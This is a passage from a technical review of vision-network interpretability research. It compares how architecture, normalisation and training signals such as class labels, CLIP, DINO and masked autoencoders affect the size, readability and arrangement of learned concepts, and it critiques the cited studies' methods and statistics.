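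They also describe a difference in the shape of the concepts. In the later layers of convolutional networks, concepts tend to cover either the entire foreground or the entire background. Concepts in transformers vary more. In the last layer of ViT-B, for example, some concepts for "snowmobile" cover small patches and others cover entire images.

This observation rests on a few diagrams, each showing a different network and a different class. ResNet-50 appears with "ant", VGG16 with "church", MViT with "crutch" and ViT-B with "snowmobile", so the class could cause the difference as easily as the architecture. Another example compares two networks on the same class, "tow truck". More than half of ResNet-50's late concepts show mainly background, while only one of MViT's does.

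Kowal and colleagues used TCAV scores, as in ACE, to measure how strongly each concept affects the class, across a larger set of classes. In the convolutional networks, nearly all last-layer concepts had a strong effect, including the background. The effects varied more in the transformers. This suggests that transformers distinguish more sharply between relevant and irrelevant concepts near the output, but it does not change the size of those concepts.

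### The Swin transformer in the 2023 comparison

Vielhaben and colleagues found that five beach wagon concepts reach η = 0.84 in their Swin transformer, close to the original-recipe ResNet-50 and far above the improved-recipe model. The transformer is also close to the original-recipe model on average over the ten classes. Two of its five beach wagon concepts relate to broader views of the car. The two passages that conflict about the ResNets both describe the transformer's concepts as broad.

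The paper calls this model "Swin-T", which is normally the name of the smallest standard Swin transformer. But the weights are timm's SwinS3base224, and "base" usually denotes a larger model. The result is therefore not directly comparable with results for the standard Swin-T.

The completeness scores also need a correction, because the chance level, *D*/*F* for concepts that span *D* of *F* dimensions, is higher with the transformer's 768 dimensions than with the ResNets' 2,048. One way to remove this advantage is

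adjusted η = (η − *D*/*F*) / (1 − *D*/*F*),

which is 0 at the chance level and 1 when the concepts capture the whole weight vector. As an illustration, suppose that the five concepts span 212 dimensions in every network.

| Network | η | Expected by chance | Adjusted η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original-recipe ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Swin transformer | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Improved-recipe ResNet-50 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

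The gap between the transformer and the original-recipe model doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, but the models' ranking stays the same. The transformer's concepts would have to span about 550 of its 768 dimensions for its adjusted score to fall to that of the improved-recipe model. The transformer's smaller feature space therefore probably doesn't explain its high score.

The score is also evidence about why η drops between the two ResNets. Researchers usually train Swin transformers with mixed images, label smoothing and an adaptive optimiser, which the improved ResNet recipe also includes. If these weights were trained this way, those ingredients do not lower η in every architecture.

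Vielhaben and colleagues point to the transformer's coarse attention windows, but the way they drew the concept maps could also make its concepts look broad. The ResNet maps are smoothly enlarged versions of a 7 by 7 grid, while the transformer's maps were enlarged only to 14 by 14, to match patches of 16 pixels. That grid matches neither the first nor the last stage of a Swin transformer, and it gives the concepts blocky outlines that are hard to compare by eye with the ResNet's smooth ones.

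The second is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each feature vector to a mean of 0 and a fixed spread. The vectors then have nearly the same length, apart from a learned adjustment. In standard Swin code, this step comes just before the final averaging, so multi-dimensional concept discovery has to use the normalised vectors.

As with the two ResNets, vector lengths affect the outlines. A faint wheel with a short vector may fall outside the outline in a ResNet-50 but inside it in the transformer, where a vector in the same direction would have almost full length. The transformer's concepts could therefore look broader even if both networks' concepts responded to the same parts of the car.

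### Tracing concepts back to pixels

*FaCT* measures the spatial extent of concepts without assuming that a feature vector describes the part of the image at the same position. It uses B-cos networks, whose modified layers make each output an exact weighted sum of the input pixels, with weights that depend on the image. A concept's activation can therefore be split exactly into pixel contributions, even if attention has moved the information to another position. The concept's size is the smallest number of pixels that make up 80% of its positive contributions, averaged over images.

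By this measure, concepts vary widely in size in both DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and a small vision transformer. For example, a "bike helmet" concept late in DenseNet-121 is small, while a "wooden texture" concept in an earlier layer of the transformer is large. Both networks also have both class-specific and widely shared concepts, even near the output. Given this variation within each network, "broad" or "narrow" is unlikely to describe all the concepts of an architecture.

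*FaCT* also measures consistency, meaning whether a concept highlights similar things in different images. It compares the highlighted regions using features from DINOv2, a separate vision network trained without labels, and subtracts the score of randomly highlighted regions. In both convolutional networks and transformers, sparse autoencoder concepts were more consistent than the network's own channels. In the third of DenseNet-121's four blocks, for example, they scored 0.39, compared with 0.11 for the channels. These results compare extraction methods within each network, so they do not establish that either architecture has more consistent concepts.

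Differences between the dictionaries would complicate such a ranking. The dictionary chosen for the last block of DenseNet-121 has 16,384 entries, of which 16 can be active at each position, while the one for the transformer's last block has 8,192 entries, of which 32 can be active. The number of entries and the number that can be active can each change how large and general the concepts appear.

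The transformer's fourth block needed a limit of 64 because lower limits led to poor accuracy, while 32 was enough for the earliest layers tested in the convolutional networks. Grid size may be one reason. If the transformer has the usual 14 by 14 grid, each position covers four times the area of a position in ResNet-50's second stage and may contain more patterns at once.

### Whether clusters follow objects

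*Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) introduces NAVE, which sorts an image's feature vectors into a chosen number of k-means clusters. It can combine vectors from several depths. To test whether the clusters match objects, Boubekki and colleagues drew a box around each segment and selected the one that best fitted an object's labelled box. They counted a success if the two boxes' overlap was more than half of the total area they covered.

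The table shows success rates, in percent, on VOC07, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, and ViT-B is a larger one.

| Network and training | 3 clusters | 5 clusters | 7 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, class labels | 53.2 | 61.2 | 44.1 |
| ViT-S, class labels | 62.0 | 68.7 | 66.0 |
| ViT-B, class labels | 49.6 | 44.1 | 39.8 |
| ViT-S, untrained | 52.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 |
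| ViT-S, DINOv2 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 61.5 |
| ViT-B, DINOv2 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 59.0 |

Boubekki and colleagues were surprised by the low scores of the ViT-B trained on class labels. They suggest that it has more parameters than it needs, and so learns spurious concepts or divides objects into less meaningful parts. They did not test this idea, but their results for other cluster counts allow a rough check. If ViT-B mainly divided objects into parts, using three clusters instead of five should often merge those parts and bring its score close to that of ViT-S. Its score rises from 44.1 to 49.6, but the untrained network's score rises more and remains higher than ViT-B's.

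At all three counts, the label-trained ViT-B does slightly worse than a ViT-S with random weights. Its clusters seem to hardly follow objects at all, rather than splitting them neatly into parts. Model size cannot fully explain this, because ViT-B scores within three points of ViT-S when both are trained with DINOv2. A more likely cause is something about these particular label-trained weights, such as their training recipe.

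ViT-S beats ResNet-50 at every cluster count on VOC07 and the two other photograph collections in the study. Boubekki and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's design. But the comparison uses published weights, and the clusters come from the last two stages of ResNet-50 but only the final layer of the transformers.

The success rate measures how well the extent of a cluster matches an object, so a higher score does not mean broader concepts. A segment can miss a car's box because it covers only a door or because it includes the road. A network's score can also change with the number of clusters. ResNet-50 loses 17 points on VOC07 when the number goes from five to seven, while ViT-S loses fewer than three.

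### How many parts a decision needs

Architectures can also differ in how they combine evidence from different parts of an image. One network might add up weak evidence from a car's wheels, windows, roof and tailgate, so that hiding the roof makes it only slightly less confident. Another might need to see either the wheels and windows together or the roof and tailgate together. If the roof were hidden, this network could still recognize the car from its wheels and windows.

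In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) call the first behaviour compositional and the second disjunctive. They divided each image into 49 patches, blurred all but a few, and searched for minimal sets of visible patches that keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence in its predicted class. An image can have several such sets. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the smaller subsets that still kept at least half of the original confidence.

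Many minimal sets of few patches each indicate disjunctive behaviour, and many surviving subsets indicate compositional behaviour. The averages below come from 5,000 ImageNet images.

| Network | Minimal sets per image | Patches per set | Surviving subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, three newer recipes | 9.5 to 11.0 | 5.9 to 6.4 | 332 to 592 |
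| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Swin-T and DeiT-S are transformers, while ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, including large filters and layer normalisation. ConvNeXt-T has far more surviving subsets than any ResNet-50, so compositional behaviour does not require attention.

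To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues trained modified versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. Shrinking the filters or the early attention windows reduced the number of surviving subsets by about 40%. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses, then removed almost 80% of the rest, reducing the number from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt-T and from 4,276 to 943 in Swin-T.

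The drop seems to reflect how fast confidence falls when patches disappear. Set size could also distort the count, because a set of six patches has 62 smaller, non-empty subsets and a set of eight has 254. But in the modified ConvNeXt-T, the two kinds of normalisation gave the same average number of minimal sets (9.3) and nearly the same average size (6.6 and 6.5 patches).

Batch normalisation and layer normalisation both replace an activation *x* with (*x* − μ)/σ and then apply a learned adjustment, but they calculate the mean μ and the spread σ differently. Batch normalisation calculates them separately for each channel, over many images, and keeps them constant after training, so one channel can become far larger than the others in a particular image. Layer normalisation calculates them across the channels within one image, which limits how much larger a single channel can be than the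 rest. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a few large activations may therefore dominate the decision in networks with batch normalisation. In the last block of ConvNeXt-T, the strongest channels were much more dominant with batch normalisation than with layer normalisation.

Architecture does not fully determine this behaviour, though. Training DeiT-S to imitate a convolutional network cut its surviving subsets from 2,408 to 468 with the normalisation unchanged. The recipe also matters, since the newer ResNet-50 recipes produced a larger number of minimal sets with fewer patches in each. That fits the idea that training on mixed images teaches a network to recognise a class from any of several parts. However, some recipes also lower a network's confidence in complete images, which may make 90% of that confidence easier to reach. The newer recipes at most doubled ResNet-50's number of surviving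 subsets, a much smaller change than normalisation caused.

These results provide little information about the size of individual concepts. A network may need eight patches because one broad concept covers all eight or because it combines eight narrow ones. However, an advantage of the method is that the analyst does not have to choose the number of concepts.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether networks use the same parts of an image. They made a heatmap with one network, revealed the highlighted pixels to another and measured how quickly its confidence rose. The networks formed five groups: convolutional networks with older training, convolutional networks with newer training, ConvNeXt models, ordinary transformers, and transformers trained to imitate convolutional networks. The original ResNet-50 and its retrained versions were in different groups, so training alone can change which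 parts a network uses. The ConvNeXt and Swin models with batch normalisation were still grouped with their own families, so normalisation, which strongly affected how the networks combined evidence, had less effect on which parts of an image they used.

### Three convolutional networks with one recipe

In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) used the same training recipe for three architectures. They trained VGG16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny from scratch for 200 passes through the data, with the same loss, batch size and augmentation. Each network learned 80 ImageNet classes at a time. They analysed three such sets of classes and saved ten versions of every network during training, which gave 90 checkpoints with accuracies from about 10% to 80%.

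CRAFT, which factorises activations into parts, was applied to the last convolutional layer of each checkpoint. The complexity of the resulting explanations, measured by how many concepts they used, was very high and almost constant across all three architectures and all levels of accuracy.

This could mean that architecture has little influence on the number of concepts behind a decision, or the measure may be unable to detect differences because it is always near the top of its scale. CRAFT requires the analyst to set the number of concepts in advance, so if importance is spread over most of them in every network, the measure mainly reflects the number chosen. ConvNeXt-Tiny's last layer can also produce negative activations, which CRAFT cannot factorise unless the analyst first removes or shifts them.

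Ordinary heatmaps did differ between the architectures, with VGG16's the most concentrated and ConvNeXt-Tiny's the most spread out. VGG16's heatmaps also became more concentrated as accuracy rose. Part of the difference between architectures may come from grid size, since VGG16's last convolutional layer has twice as many positions along each side as those of the other two networks. A heatmap also combines everything that supports a class, so a spread-out one may contain many small concepts.

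Göller and colleagues also tested how reliable the explanations were. Their results section shows that heatmaps became more sensitive to small changes in the image as accuracy rose, especially for VGG16 and ResNet-50. This contradicts their abstract, which reports that the more complex networks became less sensitive as training progressed. CRAFT's explanations were much more stable overall. They were least sensitive for VGG16 and most sensitive for accurate versions of ConvNeXt-Tiny.

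A similar conflict affects correctness, which tests whether an explanation changes when random numbers replace the network's weights. The introduction and conclusion describe correctness as a strength of the more complex networks, and the introduction adds that it improves with training. In the results, ConvNeXt-Tiny has the best average score for CRAFT, but the scores of both ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny get worse as accuracy rises. Comparing two architectures at different stages of training could therefore be misleading.

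### Which comparisons held the recipe fixed

| Comparison | Recipe across architectures | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Vielhaben and colleagues: two ResNet-50 models and a Swin transformer | not controlled | completeness for ten classes, breadth by eye for one |
| Kowal and colleagues: convolutional networks and transformers | not controlled | segment size, number of concepts and their connections |
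| *FaCT*: B-cos convolutional networks and a transformer | not controlled | pixels per concept, consistency |
| Boubekki and colleagues: ResNet-50, ViT-S and ViT-B | not controlled | match between clusters and objects |
| Jiang and colleagues: 13 networks | not controlled | patches needed for a decision |
| Jiang and colleagues: modified ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T | apparently fixed within each family | patches needed for a decision |
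| Göller and colleagues: three convolutional networks | fixed | complexity and reliability of explanations |

The studies that measured the size of concepts or segments in both convolutional networks and transformers did not control the training recipe. Göller and colleagues controlled it but included no transformer.

The modified networks from Jiang and colleagues could be used to test the effect of normalisation. Multi-dimensional concept discovery could be applied to two Swin transformers that differ only in their normalisation, using a range of concept counts and scaling all feature vectors to length 1 before drawing the maps. If the version with layer normalisation still had larger concepts, normalisation would affect spatial extent as well as how a network combines evidence. If the difference disappeared after scaling, the lengths of the transformer's feature vectors could partly explain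 why its concepts appeared broader in the 2023 comparison.

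## How labels, captions and self-supervision change concepts

Studies of the training signal can keep the architecture fixed, and most use ViT-B, the base-size vision transformer. The results of two of these studies seem to conflict on the effect of class labels. In one, a network trained on labels has poorly organised concepts in its late layers, but in the other, the same kind of network has the features that people find easiest to understand.

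### Four training signals

In supervised training, the network predicts a class label for each image. CLIP trains an image network together with a text network, so that the vector for an image lies close to the vector for its caption and far from the vectors for other captions. DINO trains on images alone. It feeds different crops of one image to two copies of a network and trains one copy to match the output of the other, whose weights are a slowly changing average of the first copy's. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides a large random share of an image's patches and learns to reconstruct their pixels from the rest.

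Each signal makes different information about the red car useful. Colour hardly helps a network predict the label "beach wagon", whereas captions often mention it. One DINO crop may show the front wheel and another the rear door, so the network has to extract something they share. A masked autoencoder needs the colour, the reflections and the line of the door frame to fill in a hidden piece of the door, but not the object's name.

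Models trained with different signals often differ in their training data as well as their recipe. Public CLIP weights are trained on images and captions from the web, while public weights for the other three methods are often trained on ImageNet. Someone comparing public weights can therefore hold the architecture fixed, but not the recipe or the data.

### Whole objects and parts

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found evidence that, in vision transformers, contrastive training, which matches several views of one image, favours whole objects, while masked training favours parts and textures. With contrastive training, the later layers drew on longer-range patterns, such as an object's shape. Masked training relied more on high-frequency information, which carries texture, and mattered most in the early layers. *A Theoretical Analysis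 of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives a similar difference mathematically, in which masked training produces diverse attention patterns and contrastive training makes attention collapse to global patterns.

These results mainly concern where a patch gets its information, which does not determine what its vector describes. For example, a vector can draw on the whole car and still describe a door. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning* that contrastive training can even encourage concepts for parts. A random crop usually shows only part of an object, such as a dog's head or its legs. The main network, or encoder, feeds a small extra network called a projector, and only the projector's outputs have to match across crops. The encoder can therefore describe a head and a pair of legs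 separately, as long as the projector turns both into something like "this dog". Researchers normally discard the projector after training.

To test this, Zhu and colleagues cut out patches around labelled points on birds and on objects in everyday photographs. They enlarged each patch to full size, ran it through the network and ranked all the other patches by their similarity to it. The score, average precision, is high when patches of the same part come first. They also ran a parallel test with whole objects.

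On the everyday photographs, the part score of MoCo v3, a contrastive method, fell from 52.3 before the projector to 36.8 after it, while its whole-object score rose from 47.7 to 55.9. The scores of DINO and a third method, iBOT, changed in the same directions, as did those of all three methods on the other image collections. A contrastive network can therefore seem to favour parts or wholes depending on whether its features are taken before or after the projector.

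The table compares seven ViT-B encoders, without projectors. For segmentation, a linear classifier labels each position of an image from frozen features. The segmentation columns give the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent.

| Network | Training signal | Object retrieval | Part retrieval | Object segmentation | Part segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | class labels | 71.2 | 44.1 | 34.9 | 27.3 |
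| MoCo v3 | matching views | 47.7 | 52.3 | 34.7 | 27.1 |
| DINO | matching views | 38.0 | 51.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 |
| MAE | hidden patches | 13.8 | 37.1 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| BEiT | hidden patches | 11.7 | 35.3 | 17.8 | 18.6 |
| CAE | hidden patches | 46.0 | 57.0 | 32.6 | 28.4 |
| iBOT | matching views and hidden patches | 53.2 | 59.2 | 38.3 | 32.2 |

DeiT, which was trained on object labels, shows the clearest preference for whole objects in this comparison, and both contrastive networks beat it on part retrieval. These results do not fit a simple division between contrastive and masked training. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that contrastive features can be better than supervised ones for tasks about parts, and that reconstruction-based networks have much in common with contrastive ones.

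The three masked networks differ from each other more than the two contrastive ones do. CAE, which predicts the features of hidden patches as well as their content, is among the best on parts. MAE and BEiT score poorly on everything. On part retrieval, they barely beat a random ranking, which would score about 33 if the test's three categories were equally common. Still, MAE trails DeiT by only 1.0 point on the segmented parts, compared with 11.6 points on the 59 object classes those parts belong to.

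The training images may matter as well. A variant of MAE trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects each, scored 32.3 on retrieving bird parts, compared with 28.5 for MAE trained on ImageNet. The variant also used a different training method, so the images may not explain the whole difference.

None of these scores measures the spatial extent of a concept. Enlarging every patch to full size, as ACE does, removes the patch's original scale, and a linear segmentation classifier can combine many small concepts into one region. The tests show which information is easy to use in a network, and a door can be easy to recognise even if no single concept in the network covers a door.

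### Reading concepts out of masked networks

MAE and BEiT may also encode more about parts than the retrieval scores suggest. When Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name bird parts, accuracy was 90.9% for DeiT, 86.9% for MAE and 55.4% for BEiT. Adding an attention layer before the classifier, to learn which patches to use, raised accuracy to 92.9% for DeiT, 92.8% for MAE and 86.5% for BEiT. This almost eliminated MAE's deficit relative to DeiT and removed most of BEiT's, so these deficits came mostly from how the linear classifier used the features.

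*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simple classifiers could detect named concepts in the features of two publicly released versions of ConvNeXt V2-L, a large convolutional network. Both versions first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. One had no further training, while the other was then trained with labels on ImageNet, first on about 22,000 classes and then on the usual 1,000.

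Their main test used artificial images with 16 abstract patterns placed at random positions and scales. For each pattern, they trained a linear classifier on 500 images with the pattern and 500 without it. The classifier received one feature vector for the whole image, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. A separate classifier learned to sort the images into three classes defined by rules about the patterns. They ran a similar test with four bee traits, such as a fuzzy body or a green head.

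| Network | Training signal | Pattern accuracy | Class accuracy, artificial images | Bee feature accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2-L | hidden patches, then labels | 93.3% | 99.3% | 96.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | hidden patches only | 56.9% | 94.7% | 68.3% |
| ViT-B | DINO | 92.8% | 99.7% | 96.2% |
| ViT-B | captions (SigLIP 2) | 91.6% | 99.0% | 84.4% |
| ViT-B | MAE | 79.4% | 97.7% | 85.5% |

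Classifiers could hardly detect the patterns in ConvNeXt V2-L without supervised training, although they could still predict the class. Mirhaji and colleagues also used the detected patterns to choose which of six logical rules applied to each image. This worked for 93.7% of the images with supervised training and 54.0% without it.

Despite the low pattern accuracy, the class accuracy of 94.7% suggests that the features carry some information about the patterns, since the patterns define the class. However, the test did not rule out that the classifier used the backgrounds instead. The class classifier also had 15,000 training images, compared with 1,000 for each pattern. But lack of data is unlikely to be the main reason for the low pattern accuracy, because increasing the number of images per pattern from 200 to 1,000 raised it only from 54.9% to 56.9%. An attention layer might recover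 much of the missing information, as it did for BEiT.

DINO did about as well without labels, so labels are not the only way to make concepts readable. The supervised version of ConvNeXt V2-L was also trained on more images and for longer, so labels may not account for the entire gain. The experiment used one random seed, and Mirhaji and colleagues call their comparisons of training signals descriptive rather than causal.

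The comparison also does not show how broad the concepts are, because a linear classifier can detect a pattern equally well whether the network represents it with one direction or with ten that each cover some of its positions and sizes.

### How a network arranges its concepts

*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) studied how concepts are arranged relative to each other, which detecting them one at a time does not show. It examined four ViT-B/16 networks, one trained on labels and the others trained with CLIP, DINO and MAE.

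Their method is a successor to multi-dimensional concept discovery. It drops the assumption that concepts are flat subspaces and allows a concept to be any connected cluster of feature vectors, even a curved one. They took a quarter of the ImageNet training images and, in each layer, averaged blocks of 4 by 4 neighbouring patches. They kept one average from each image, usually from near the centre. They then reduced each vector from 768 numbers to at most 50 with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring vectors together. Finally, the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN searched for dense regions separated by sparser ones and treated the remaining vectors as noise.

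HDBSCAN determines the number of concept clusters itself, but the analyst still sets the minimum cluster size, which affects how finely the method divides the data. The method can't measure spatial extent, because it uses one region of fixed size from each image.

To compare two layers or two networks, Vielhaben and colleagues generalise the Rand index, which is the fraction of pairs of feature vectors that two clusterings either both group together or both separate. Suppose a layer puts two wheels in one cluster and two windows in another, while the next layer groups both wheels with the first window and leaves the second window alone. The layers agree on three of the six pairs (the two wheels, and each wheel with the second window), so the index is 0.5.

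In the generalised version, each vector has a degree of membership in every concept. Write *s*(*i*, *j*) for the similarity between the memberships of vectors *i* and *j*, scaled from 0 to 1. The alignment of clusterings *P* and *Q* is

alignment = 1 − average over all pairs of |*s*_P(*i*, *j*) − *s*_Q(*i*, *j*)|.

This formula does not subtract the agreement expected by chance, which can be large. Two unrelated clusterings that each divide the vectors into 100 equal groups would agree on about 98% of pairs, because both place most pairs in different groups. Differences in alignment are therefore hard to interpret when the number of concepts also differs.

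As a check, Vielhaben and colleagues assumed that each layer should be most similar to one of its neighbours. Depending on the network, this held for 90% to 100% of layers with the new method, 81% to 100% with k-means, and 70% to 90% with the older method, which uses flat subspaces. The new method had a slight advantage, because the other two had to use the number of concepts it had found. Since k-means did nearly as well, the check gives only modest support for curved concepts in patch vectors.

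In CLIP, DINO and MAE, concepts changed gradually, with a mild break between layers 6 and 7. After the break, concepts corresponded more closely to ImageNet classes and less to positions in the image. In the supervised network, concepts changed abruptly between layers 9 and 10. They matched the classes much better, and their number and average dimension jumped.

Vielhaben and colleagues also drew maps that place concepts with similar memberships close together. At layer 6, the maps of all four networks looked about equally well organised, mainly by structures, shapes and object parts. At layer 11, the CLIP, DINO and MAE maps kept dog concepts together, and the DINO and MAE maps also grouped human body parts such as necks, shoulders and legs. The supervised network's map was much less organised by meaning. This may be because a network trained to tell many dog breeds apart benefits from separating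 similar concepts.

Another possible explanation is the projector, a module that turns descriptions of parts into descriptions of whole objects during contrastive training and that researchers then remove. A supervised network has only a linear classifier after its last layer, so its late layers must make this conversion. It might be fairer to compare those late layers with the contrastive networks' projectors.

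The evidence is weakest from layer 8 onwards, where the supervised network differs most from the others. UMAP distorts the distances between its feature vectors there much more than in the other networks. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that its clusters are less trustworthy in these layers, and repeated runs gave less consistent results. They judged the organisation of the maps by eye. The images also came from the ImageNet training set, so the supervised network had already seen them with their labels, which may exaggerate how closely its concepts follow the classes.

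According to the abstract, more supervision goes with less semantic structure. But each training signal is represented by only one network, so other differences between the four networks could easily explain this ordering. The contrast between the supervised network and the other three is clearer than any ordering among CLIP, DINO and MAE.

### How readable single features are

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people find supervised features easier to understand. They compared two supervised vision transformers with four foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use. Of these four, CLIP and SigLIP learned from captioned images, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. All six models were ViT-B networks except one supervised model, a smaller ViT-S.

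For each network, they trained a sparse autoencoder on patch vectors from the last layer, or the second-to-last for the supervised models. Each dictionary had ten times as many entries as the vectors had dimensions, and 38 entries could be active per patch. They chose 559 images from different categories and selected the three features that contributed most to the network's prediction for each image. This makes the comparison fairer than choosing features at random, because the features come from the same images and play similar roles. They left out features active on more than 10% of patches, which removed some of the broadest ones.

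In the main task, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and an artificial image designed to activate it. They then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image. Earlier studies had asked people to choose between two images, so participants could rule out the wrong answer without understanding the feature. Colin and colleagues showed this by replacing the example images with nearly uninformative ones. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing.

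Localizability scores a click by comparing the heatmap value at that point with the rest of the heatmap. A click at the heatmap's mean value scores 0.5, and one at its highest value scores 1. If 80% of the pixels lie below the mean, a click on a pixel that ranks above 95% of all pixels scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or 0.875.

Other participants described features in their own words, and Colin and colleagues measured how similar the descriptions of the same feature were. The analysis of both tasks covered 377 participants. The table gives localizability on a scale of 0 to 100, first with clicks scored against the original heatmaps and then with the same clicks scored against heatmaps from another method, HSIC.

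| Network | Training signal | Localizability | Localizability with HSIC | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S | class labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.433 |

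The supervised ViT-B comes first in every column, but the size of its lead depends on the heatmap method. With HSIC, it is less than two points ahead of DINOv3 and CLIP, and both overtake ViT-S. In the original scores, ViT-B leads CLIP and DINOv3 by about six points. However, networks trained with the same kind of signal differ by 5.7 points for the supervised pair and 8.3 for the caption-trained pair, so the training signal need not be the reason for ViT-B's lead.

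Differences between the dictionaries do not seem to explain the ranking. When Colin and colleagues retrained each dictionary with a different random seed, between 50% and 84% of a network's features had a close match. When they used only those features, both supervised networks still ranked ahead of all four foundation models.

How easily participants understood a network was not related to how well it classified images, segmented them or grouped the parts of an object. Their confidence was also a poor guide to localizability, since they were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest.

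### Locality and coarse similarity

The best predictor of readability was locality, meaning how strongly a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it by applying the Hoyer formula to each heatmap:

H(*x*) = (√*n* − ‖*x*‖₁/‖*x*‖₂) / (√*n* − 1).

Here *n* is the number of pixels, ‖*x*‖₁ is the sum of their values (none of which is negative), and ‖*x*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a heatmap of 16 pixels, H is 0 if all pixels have the same value and 1 if only one is nonzero. If four pixels have a value of 1 and the rest are 0, ‖*x*‖₁ is 4 and ‖*x*‖₂ is 2, so H = (4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or 0.67.

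Locality correlated with localizability across the six networks (0.91). This result comes closest, among those on training signals, to a finding about spatial extent. It suggests that the less readable foundation models have more spread-out features. DINOv3 fits the pattern, since its training explicitly promotes local features and it is easier to read than DINOv2.

The formula ignores where the active pixels are, so four pixels in the corners score the same as four in a block. A second measure, based on how well heatmaps compress, does depend on grouping, but its correlation with localizability was weaker (−0.64) and could be due to chance. The negative value means that more compressible heatmaps went with more readable features. Locality and localizability also come from the same type of heatmap, which may inflate their correlation. Agreement between descriptions, which does not use heatmap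 scores, still had a correlation of 0.82 with locality.

Readability also correlated with coarse similarity, the extent to which a network's judgements of broad similarity match people's. For example, people might judge a buffalo to be more like a spider than like grass. The correlation with localizability was 0.84 on one dataset of such judgements and 0.71 on another, though the second result could be due to chance. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as how similar two butterfly species are, showed no clear relationship with readability.

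With only six networks, these correlations cannot establish a cause. Colin and colleagues tested nine properties in the main analysis, some of which measure the same kind of similarity on different datasets. A strict correction for nine tests would require a p-value below about 0.006. The p-values are 0.011 for the link between locality and localizability and 0.036 for the link with coarse similarity, so neither would pass. Locality and coarse similarity may also rise together, in which case six networks are too few to separate their effects.

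A network can have more diffuse features without representing fewer concepts per image. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counted the strongest features for each image across layers, in vision networks paired with a language model. The average was about five for CLIP and nine for DINOv2. CLIP was easier to interpret in the click test, but a comparison of two networks cannot show whether the number of features affects interpretability.

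### Whether the two results conflict

*Beyond Scalars* examines the arrangement of many concepts, while the click test examines one feature at a time, so a network could do badly on one and well on the other. Suppose a network has three features, for poodle muzzles, spaniel ears and car wheels, and each is active only on the right part of the image. If their directions are all perpendicular, the two dog features are as far from each other as from the wheel, and a map of the concepts looks disorganised. If the dog features are 30 degrees apart, the map looks organised. The click test would give the same result in both cases, because a person could locate all three features whatever the angles between their directions.

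Label training could plausibly produce the perpendicular version, because telling breeds apart depends on distinctive local details and the task doesn't require breeds to stay close together. This would reconcile the two results.

Coarse similarity makes this explanation less convincing because it also depends on how concepts are arranged. In the click study, networks with more readable features tended to arrange objects more as people do. If labels generally disrupted the arrangement of concepts, the supervised ViT-B should have matched people poorly, but it had the most readable features. The studies may disagree because one compared similarities between objects with human judgements, while the other mapped concepts from small image regions and judged the maps by eye. They also share only two kinds of network, a supervised ViT-B and CLIP.

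The NAVE comparison is inconclusive because label training was associated with poor object clusters in ViT-B but not in ViT-S. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) point out in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* that little research compares networks rather than explanation methods.

A direct test would apply both measurements to the same networks, including a masked autoencoder, which the click study left out. Researchers could measure the arrangement of concepts in the original 768 dimensions to avoid the distortion from UMAP. For each pair of concepts, they would compare the distance between the average feature vectors with the distance between the categories in WordNet, a database that places poodles and spaniels under dogs. To find out whether the training signal is the cause, they would also have to train the networks on the same images, for the same number of passes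 and with several random seeds. If breed labels push dog concepts apart, training the same network with coarser labels should leave them closer together.

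## How class labels, fine-tuning and training time change concepts

Two networks that learn from class labels can have very different tasks, such as separating animals from objects or poodles from spaniels. If labels determine the semantic generality of concepts, changing the number of classes should change it even when the architecture, images and recipe stay the same. Later training on a new task could also change the concepts, as could the length of the original training.

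### Why the number of classes could matter

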